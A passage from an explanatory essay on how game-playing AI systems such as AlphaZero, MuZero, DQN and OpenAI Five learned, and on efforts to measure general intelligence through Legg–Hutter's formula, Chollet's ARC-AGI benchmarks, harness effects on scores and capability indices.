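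According to Quanta Magazine, Arthur Samuel of IBM had already written a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly by playing against itself, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, did the same for backgammon with a program that reached expert level. The later systems used far more computing power and added deep neural networks, which turn an input such as a board position into an output through many layers of adjustable numbers.

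### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by studying human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play*, then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, repeats four steps:

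1. **Network.** A neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, its estimate of the final result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). At first these numbers are meaningless.
2. **Tree search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a new position, uses the network to evaluate it and updates the averages for the moves that led there.
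3. **Self-play.** The program chooses moves for both sides, favouring those the search visited most, until the game ends. The rules then supply the true result, *z*.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z*, and *p* closer to the search's own preferences. The next games use the improved network.

The search has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule, which for short searches is roughly

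score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n).

*Q* is the move's average value so far, here on a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of visits to it, and *N* is the total for all moves. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations.

| Move | Average value | Network's probability | Visits | Bonus | Score |
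|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 60% | 80 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 35% | 19 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.20 | 5% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The next simulation explores B, which looks nearly as good as A but has been visited much less often. If the search stopped here, its move probabilities would be the moves' shares of visits (80%, 19% and 1%). The update would then raise the network's probability for A from 60% towards 80%. Over many games, the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find.

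AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, about 1,360 a second, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and won a match against it with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a longer match in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It took 57% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 52 Elo points. That advantage is clear but modest, partly because strong chess programs draw so often.

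AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in that match, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its search was much closer to the selective search Shannon had wanted. It also averaged the values in each branch instead of applying minimax. A neural network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Minimax can pass a single large mistake all the way up the tree, whereas averaging tends to cancel mistakes out.

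The program had no opening book and no list of chess features, yet it found the most popular human openings by itself. It was given the exact rules, which it used to work out the result of every move in its search. DeepMind used the same general method for each game but trained a separate network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

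### Learning the rules as well

Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero had used them to find the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. In their program, MuZero, a neural network learned to do this work in three parts:

- one part turns recent boards or screens into a list of numbers, the "hidden state";
- another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward;
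- the last takes a hidden state and predicts its value and the best actions.

Training adjusts MuZero's hidden state only to improve predictions of rewards, values and moves over the next five steps, so the state does not have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go.

MuZero could plan ahead without the rules, but it still needed a program that enforced them to practise. It played millions of games in an ordinary simulator, which listed the legal moves in the current position, supplied the true score and could easily restart the game.

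In 2018 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that there was "a huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned one, especially if the reality was complex. MuZero's results partly support him. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the true rules, even in searches 100 times as long as those used in training. In Atari video games, performance stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations per search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate there. The model also predicted only one result for each action in a given state, whereas someone picking up a wet glass may or may not drop it.

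### What an Atari score means

DeepMind had begun with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, a network that received only the screen's pixels and the score. It estimated the future points from each joystick action. If an action earned one point and the best estimate for the next screen was 10, then with future points discounted by 1%, the target for that action would be 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. DQN would move its old estimate towards that target. The method beat earlier ones on six of seven games and reached expert level on three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended it to 49 games.

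Scores in different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them with the formula

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

A normalised score of 0% equals the result of pressing buttons at random, and 100% equals a human tester's result. In the 2015 results for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, which gave DQN a normalised score of 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple, random play and DQN both scored 0 and the tester scored 4,367, so DQN's normalised score was 0%.

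These percentages can be misleading. DeepMind's tester had practised each game for only about two hours, so 100% was far below the level of the best players. Researchers later settled on a set of 57 games and usually reported the median, which is the 29th score in ranked order. An agent that scored 2,000% on 29 games and 0% on the other 28 would have a median of 2,000%.

MuZero had a higher median score than *Agent57* (2020), a DeepMind system designed to do well on every game, but MuZero failed completely on some games.

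| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Median over 57 games | 2,041% | 1,933% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 197% |
| Skiing | −101% | 101% |

Agent57 was the first system to beat the human score on all 57 games, though only narrowly in Skiing. Skiing penalises missed gates only at the finish, which makes it hard to learn which turns were mistakes. Agent57 automatically adjusted how much it explored and how far ahead it counted rewards.

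It also needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. In Alien, it scored about 3,100 after the first billion frames and 253,000 by the end. MEME, the agent introduced in the paper, scored 41,000 after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play. Better methods had greatly reduced the practice required, though the human tester still needed much less.

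### Centuries of practice

The board games and most of the Atari games hide little from the player. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only the areas near their own forces, choose from a huge range of actions and must decide while the game keeps running. In 2018 Quanta Magazine described StarCraft II as a game that AI still could not beat.

OpenAI Five, a team of five AI agents, beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years against itself in ten months. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over three years of play. OpenAI had simplified the game by allowing only 17 of more than 100 characters and banning items that let players control several units at once. The agents received lists of facts about the game instead of reading the screen. When OpenAI opened the system to the public, it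 won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, though a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human StarCraft II players and then practised against other versions of itself. The agents that beat two professionals in December 2018 each had up to 200 years of practice. They played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and could take in everything their units saw without moving a camera. DeepMind later removed most of these simplifications and limited how fast the agents could act. Even then, with a separate network for each race, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

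### Why practice was so cheap

These results suggest why machines became so good at games. Learning by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, which is practical only if a computer can run them quickly. Programmers can reproduce a game exactly in software and have the computer score every attempt. In a two-player game, the learner can play against a copy of itself, which gives it an opponent of the right strength. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that whenever such a system discovers something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you."

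A robot has none of these advantages. At one attempt a minute, day and night, it would need 84 years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played. Practising in a simulator would be faster, but *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that hand-built simulators are expensive and cover too few situations.

For a machine learning a game, being able to practice easily can matter more than having full information. In 2017 the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days, although it could not see their cards. A computer can deal and score millions of poker hands, and the hidden cards come from a known deck.

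But a simulator is not enough. Programmers had exact chess simulators in the 1950s, but not the computing power or the networks to learn from them. DQN could restart Montezuma's Revenge any number of times and still scored nothing, because random actions almost never reached the first reward. A simulator is not always necessary, either. DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded in predicting how proteins fold by learning mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured, though in 2018 researchers had hoped that methods like AlphaZero's would help. Scientists could check AlphaFold's answers, as a computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming.

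### When the game changed slightly

If the systems had learned general ideas about balls, walls or territory, they should have coped with small changes to their games. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested this with their own version of Breakout. They trained a standard reinforcement learning agent, then moved the paddle up a little, and the agent averaged less than one point per game. A second version of the agent, which also received the positions of objects, averaged about 11. The team's own system, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged about 41. This system did not have to find the objects in the picture, so it solved only part of the problem. Still, the reinforcement learning agents had clearly learned something much narrower than how to bounce a ball.

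The Atari tests had not revealed this weakness because agents trained and were tested on the same game. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates new levels. Agents usually did much better on levels they had practised, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In BigFish, a standard agent trained on 200 levels averaged about nine points on those levels and four on new ones. By 2021 Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus had raised these scores to about 22 and 18.5, partly by discouraging the network from relying on details that identify a particular level. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from 2026, presents entire games that are unfamiliar, without explaining the rules.

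In 2018 DeepMind trained a single network, IMPALA, on all 57 Atari games and on a separate set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. Practice on one three-dimensional task seemed to help with others. But on the Atari games, the shared network had a median score of about 60%, compared with 192% for networks trained on one game each.

Superhuman programs had weaknesses too. KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save its stones. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, although the attacker itself loses to ordinary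 amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others, one of which used repeated rounds of attack and retraining. The defenses worked against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly eight or nine games out of ten.

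In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) found weaknesses in TiZero, a strong system for a football video game. His program divided the pitch into 160 areas and searched for starting positions from which TiZero did much worse than another player would. Some of the failures involved the offside rule.

A system trained by self-play mostly encounters positions that arise between players like itself. An opponent with a strange style therefore creates a distribution shift, producing positions unlike those in training even though the rules are the same. Elo ratings can easily fail to reflect how the system handles this shift, because they come from games against opponents trying to play well in the usual way.

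### Games that resemble open worlds

Minecraft gives players a vast, randomly generated landscape and no fixed goal. They can dig, build, farm or fight, and making advanced tools requires a long chain of steps. In 2022 OpenAI trained an agent called VPT on 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Using mouse and keyboard controls, VPT made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute attempts. A skilled player takes about 20 minutes to make one. A year later, Voyager used the language model GPT-4 to write small programs that controlled the game, and it saved the useful ones for later. It relied on GPT-4's existing knowledge of Minecraft and on special commands for actions such as moving to a location.

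DeepMind's DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, by practising partly inside a model of the game it had learned itself, although the researchers made blocks break faster. Minecraft also has important features of a bounded task. Its list of items is finite, its recipes never change, and a program can detect exactly when the player has a diamond.

*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent from ByteDance that plays Genshin Impact, a game of exploration, fighting and puzzles. The agent receives an image of the screen five times a second and controls the mouse and keyboard. ByteDance took a model that already handled images and text and trained it on 1,731 hours (about 72 days) of recorded human play, followed by smaller sets of instructions and examples of reasoning. Lumine completed a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as people do. Because it learned by imitation,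 it did not need centuries of practice.

Lumine's skill also transferred further than that of the earlier agents. Without more training, it finished an hour-long mission in a region it had never seen. It also completed a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which lasts about five hours. This is good evidence of transfer, though the games have similar controls and conventions, and Star Rail comes from the same developer as the game Lumine was trained on. Designers also gave the missions a clear next step, and a player who fails can try again.

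*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these aids. Fourteen AI models each controlled a character in a shared world for seven hours. The characters had to eat and rest, and could farm, make equipment, build a house or explore dungeons. The models could not recover wasted materials, and the world did not restart. All the models used the same harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. They could also write programs to do repetitive work. The table gives selected scores out of 100.

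| Model | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 48.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.3 | 18.5 |

The ranking is uncertain because there was only one run, and time spent on a house left less for dungeons. Claude Opus 5.5 came first without building anything. The models' specific mistakes are more informative. Five models completed all 37 pieces of a house, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then moved on without fitting a lock. The lock required two pieces of wood and one stone, and its instructions were on the same page as those for the house. The game counted the pieces up to 37 but had no counter for the lock.

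Most models recovered when the game reported an error, though sometimes slowly. MiMo-V2.6-Pro tried to build on unsuitable sites 468 times before it finished choosing valid ones. The models had more trouble when nothing prompted them. Ten learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one kind of meal. The models also barely cooperated. Two pairs formed parties but never entered a dungeon together, and the only completed trade between models was two pieces of cloth for one of wood.

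ASIWorld is still much more constrained than a household. The models had a written guide to the rules and a set of permitted actions, and began with a course of up to ten lessons. The designers had fixed the number of dungeon floors, tools and house parts in advance. Lin and colleagues could score everything from the server's records, which showed, for example, whether each door had a lock.

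## Measuring how fast a system learns something new, 2007–2026

A program can earn a high Elo rating or Atari score without being able to learn anything else. Since 2007, several researchers have tried to measure how broad a system's abilities are, or how quickly it picks up a new one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed about 70 definitions of intelligence, condensed them into one (the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments), and expressed it as a formula.

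### A sum over every possible world

Legg and Hutter's measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is an environment, which is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game is one example.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, provided the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
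- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

One of Legg and Hutter's simplest environments rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time. Suppose the shortest program for this game is 20 bits long and the shortest for chess is 1,000 bits (both lengths are invented). The button game then has a weight of about one in a million, and chess a weight of about 10^−301. Chess would add almost nothing to Deep Blue's score, and Deep Blue could not play the button game at all. Legg and Hutter concluded that a very basic program that only records which actions have been rewarded would outscore Deep Blue.

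Nobody can compute the formula, partly because it has infinitely many terms but more basically because it depends on K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without producing anything will eventually finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore used a sample of small random programs as environments and ranked simple learning algorithms by their results. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different language could change which of two agents scored higher.

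Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Under these weights, an everyday task such as cooking would count for even less than chess, because an accurate description of a kitchen would need a far longer program. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the senses.

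### What skill can hide

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that human intelligence is itself specialised and that a universal scale was not a reasonable goal. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet proposed judging machines on the kinds of task that people can learn.

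He also thought that testing skill at a single task was a mistake, and his main example was chess. In 1973 Allen Newell had listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess requires. People do need these abilities to play chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so anyone who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned other things instead. A program's skill is not evidence of the same ability, because its developers can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's team did, or supply practice, as OpenAI did with the 45,000 years of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played.

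Chollet pointed out that, given unlimited data, even a lookup table could master any video game and still be unable to do anything else. The table would store a huge number of situations with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation by using the action stored for the most similar one.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

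(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the score is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in practice. If a system can pass the test by repeating what worked in practice, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

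Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks. The first starts with 0.1 of the solution and needs 0.3 more from experience. The second starts with 0.6 and needs another 0.6, because it has to see some things more than once. The totals are 0.4 and 1.2, so the first system is three times as intelligent by this definition. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games would greatly lower its score.

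Chollet's quantities also depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A practical objection is that someone choosing a surgeon or a household robot usually wants proven skill, however long it took to acquire. Chollet agreed that a test of skill is fine when the task is all anyone wants from the system, but he considered it inadequate when the system will meet situations its makers could not foresee, such as a robot having to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen.

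### Puzzles with no instructions

Chollet's practical substitute for his formula was a set of 1,000 puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. On average, a puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, the first grid contains small scattered shapes, some of them repeated, and the second contains only the shape that appears most often. Without being told to count anything, the solver has to notice that the coloured cells form objects, that some of the objects match, and that the most common one is the answer. It then has to choose the new grid's size and draw it from scratch.

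Chollet wrote the puzzles to require only knowledge close to what people are born with or acquire very early, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle was different, and he kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. He had little evidence at first of how well people could do. He had three people with high IQs try the puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

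The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it tested the second set on more than 400 people without training, and a typical puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds in the first set.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
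|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, with very heavy computing | 87.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | 24% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
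| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

The contest entries ran under tight computing limits, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the large commercial models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also lists a slightly higher score for the 2024 contest, 55.5%, by a team called MindsAI. The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entries of 2024 used test-time training, which means they continued to adjust a neural network for each new puzzle.

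For years, making language models larger did little to raise their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply when OpenAI introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering. The benchmark therefore detected a real change in what the models could do.

But the foundation came to doubt the high scores that followed. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The ARC data files use those codes, but the foundation's prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colour codes. This strongly suggests that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, even though Chollet had designed the test to prevent systems from gaining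 skill through practice. He had acknowledged in 2019 that his hopes for ARC might turn out as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess.

### Games with no instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games and kept 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo command and a click. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, such as flowers, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the designers wanted the games to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

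The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore means that some people could solve each game, and a typical person would do worse. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

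A player scores well by finishing a level in few actions. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. "Human actions" is roughly the middle result among the people who completed that level. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. Suppose an AI system completes the first three levels, matches the human figure on the first and takes twice as many actions on the other two. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is

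(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%.

The system finished three of the five levels but received less than a sixth of the credit. A system that finished every level with five times as many actions as a human would score only 4%, and the foundation stops attempts at that limit to save money. The scores below 1% at launch therefore don't mean that models completed fewer than 1% of levels, though they had clearly failed to understand most of the games.

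Six months later, GPT-6 Astra understood nearly all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and what it planned to do next. In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. In effect, it built a simulator of the game and searched it for good moves, as a chess program does. Unlike chess programmers, who start with the rules, Astra had to discover them by playing.

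### The dispute over memory

Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. The difference came from the harness, and especially from how it handled memory.

A model like Astra reasons privately before each action. The foundation's standard harness let the model carry forward the notes in its replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. In July 2026, after the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, OpenAI complained that this made Sol work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

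OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with two features from its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on private games with and without these features, using different amounts of reasoning.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
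|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two setups. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still a very large improvement in a few months.

The foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. In early tests, outside researchers built harnesses after studying a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied strategies that suited some games, so the higher score partly reflected the researchers' intelligence. This objection applies much less to OpenAI's memory features, which were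 not written for ARC games.

The standard harness treats every company's model alike, which makes it useful for ranking them. The version with memory is fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The foundation now publishes both scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used another harness and reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. The foundation doesn't verify outside results by default.

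### What the fast learner already had

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions even when machines could finish the games. Instead, once leading models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people do.

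This still doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's definition. His formula divides by experience and prior knowledge, but counting actions measures only the experience gained within the game. Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and nobody has measured how much of it helped. The designers invented unfamiliar games to make prior knowledge useless, but they could not remove its benefit entirely.

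Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Researchers disagree about whether a system's use of resources bears on its intelligence. Legg and Hutter thought it did not, remarking that if a rat learned as well as a person with a smaller brain, nobody would call the rat more intelligent.

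The games also remain much closer to chess than to everyday tasks such as cooking. The rules and the goal are hidden at first, but the same action in the same state always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and a program can check exactly when a level is complete. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that ARC tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle.

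### Adding up many tests

If one kind of puzzle is too narrow, researchers can combine many tests. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, published in 2025. It assumes that each model *m* has a single capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which reflects how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

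This has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score about 88%. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores from dozens of benchmarks. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks that were used.

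Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. An index score has no meaning outside the index, unlike a time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of a task. A single number also hides differences between models. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for patterns that remained after accounting for overall capability. In the largest pattern, some models were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision, while others had the opposite strengths. Models of the two types could have the same index score but suit quite different jobs. The index also measures little of the competence needed for physical tasks such as kitchen work, because it relies mainly on tests that a model can take on a computer.

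*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems separately on ten broad abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and several kinds of memory. A system can earn up to ten points for each by matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

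The total score does not show that zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system could reach 90 points and still behave like someone with amnesia. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, since psychology does not establish that hearing and mathematics matter equally. None of the ten abilities covers using one's hands, so a machine could in principle score 100 without being able to wash a plate.

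Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had suggested a looser scheme in 2023. Their *Levels of AGI* rates a system's performance on a scale from unskilled to better than every person, and separately labels the system as narrow or general. Deep Blue is in the second-highest performance level, but as a narrow system. The chatbots of 2023 are classed as general, but only at the lowest level of AI, roughly equal to an unskilled person. Separating performance from generality avoids averaging chess with everything else. The scheme does not specify which tasks a general system has to do, and it largely excludes physical work.

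### Can a list of tasks stand for everything?

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no benchmark can measure general ability, however many tasks it contains. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover walks through rooms of assorted objects in a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, then finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

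Raji and colleagues discussed popular tests of image recognition and language. Particular people had built these tests at a particular time from the data they could get, but other researchers treated good scores as progress towards general intelligence. Adding more to the tests would not solve the problem, they argued, because someone would still have to choose what to include. They accepted benchmarks for well-defined tasks, but for anything broader they recommended other methods, such as examining a system's errors closely.

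Defenders of general tests can reply that a test doesn't have to include every task to predict performance on the rest. An IQ test has only a few dozen questions, yet people's results correlate with their success at many other mental tasks, and Chollet cited this in support of ARC. Morris and colleagues agreed that nobody could list every task, and proposed a "living benchmark" that people would keep adding tasks to. Legg and Hutter had earlier compared testing for intelligence to testing for randomness. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence of numbers is random, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Mathematicians define randomness in an ideal way and treat the checks as imperfect evidence.

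These replies show that a finite test could be informative, but not that any particular test is. The evidence from IQ tests comes from people, and Chollet had argued that skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn in people but not in machines. The same may be true of skill at ARC puzzles. In 2019 he listed several weaknesses of his benchmark, including that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else.

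Results from 2026 allow a first, rough comparison between ARC scores and performance on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, but it failed most of the RoboWits robot tasks and left the lock off its house in ASIWorld. Neither result cleanly tests whether ARC scores carry over to other tasks, because the robot tasks also required controlling two arms and Astra ran ASIWorld only once. But the missing lock points to one difference between the tests. ARC games show players which level they have reached, while nothing in ASIWorld prompted Astra to finish the house.

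## Language models: wide knowledge and uneven skill, 2018–2026

In 2018 OpenAI and Google each trained a neural network to fill in missing words in ordinary text. This training doesn't need people to label the data, because the original text supplies the answers. Within a few years, language models trained this way had learned much of the everyday knowledge that Douglas Lenat's staff had spent decades typing into Cyc.

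### Common sense as a by-product

A model like OpenAI's takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, a program computes a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty on the same passage.

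A language model can predict the next word only so well from grammar alone. After "She dropped the wine glass on the stone floor and it", both "sang" and "shattered" are grammatical. A network predicts better if its parameters also reflect something about glass, stone and falling. People seldom write that glass breaks on stone, but they write many sentences that make sense only because it does. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 5,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

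### The trophy and the suitcase

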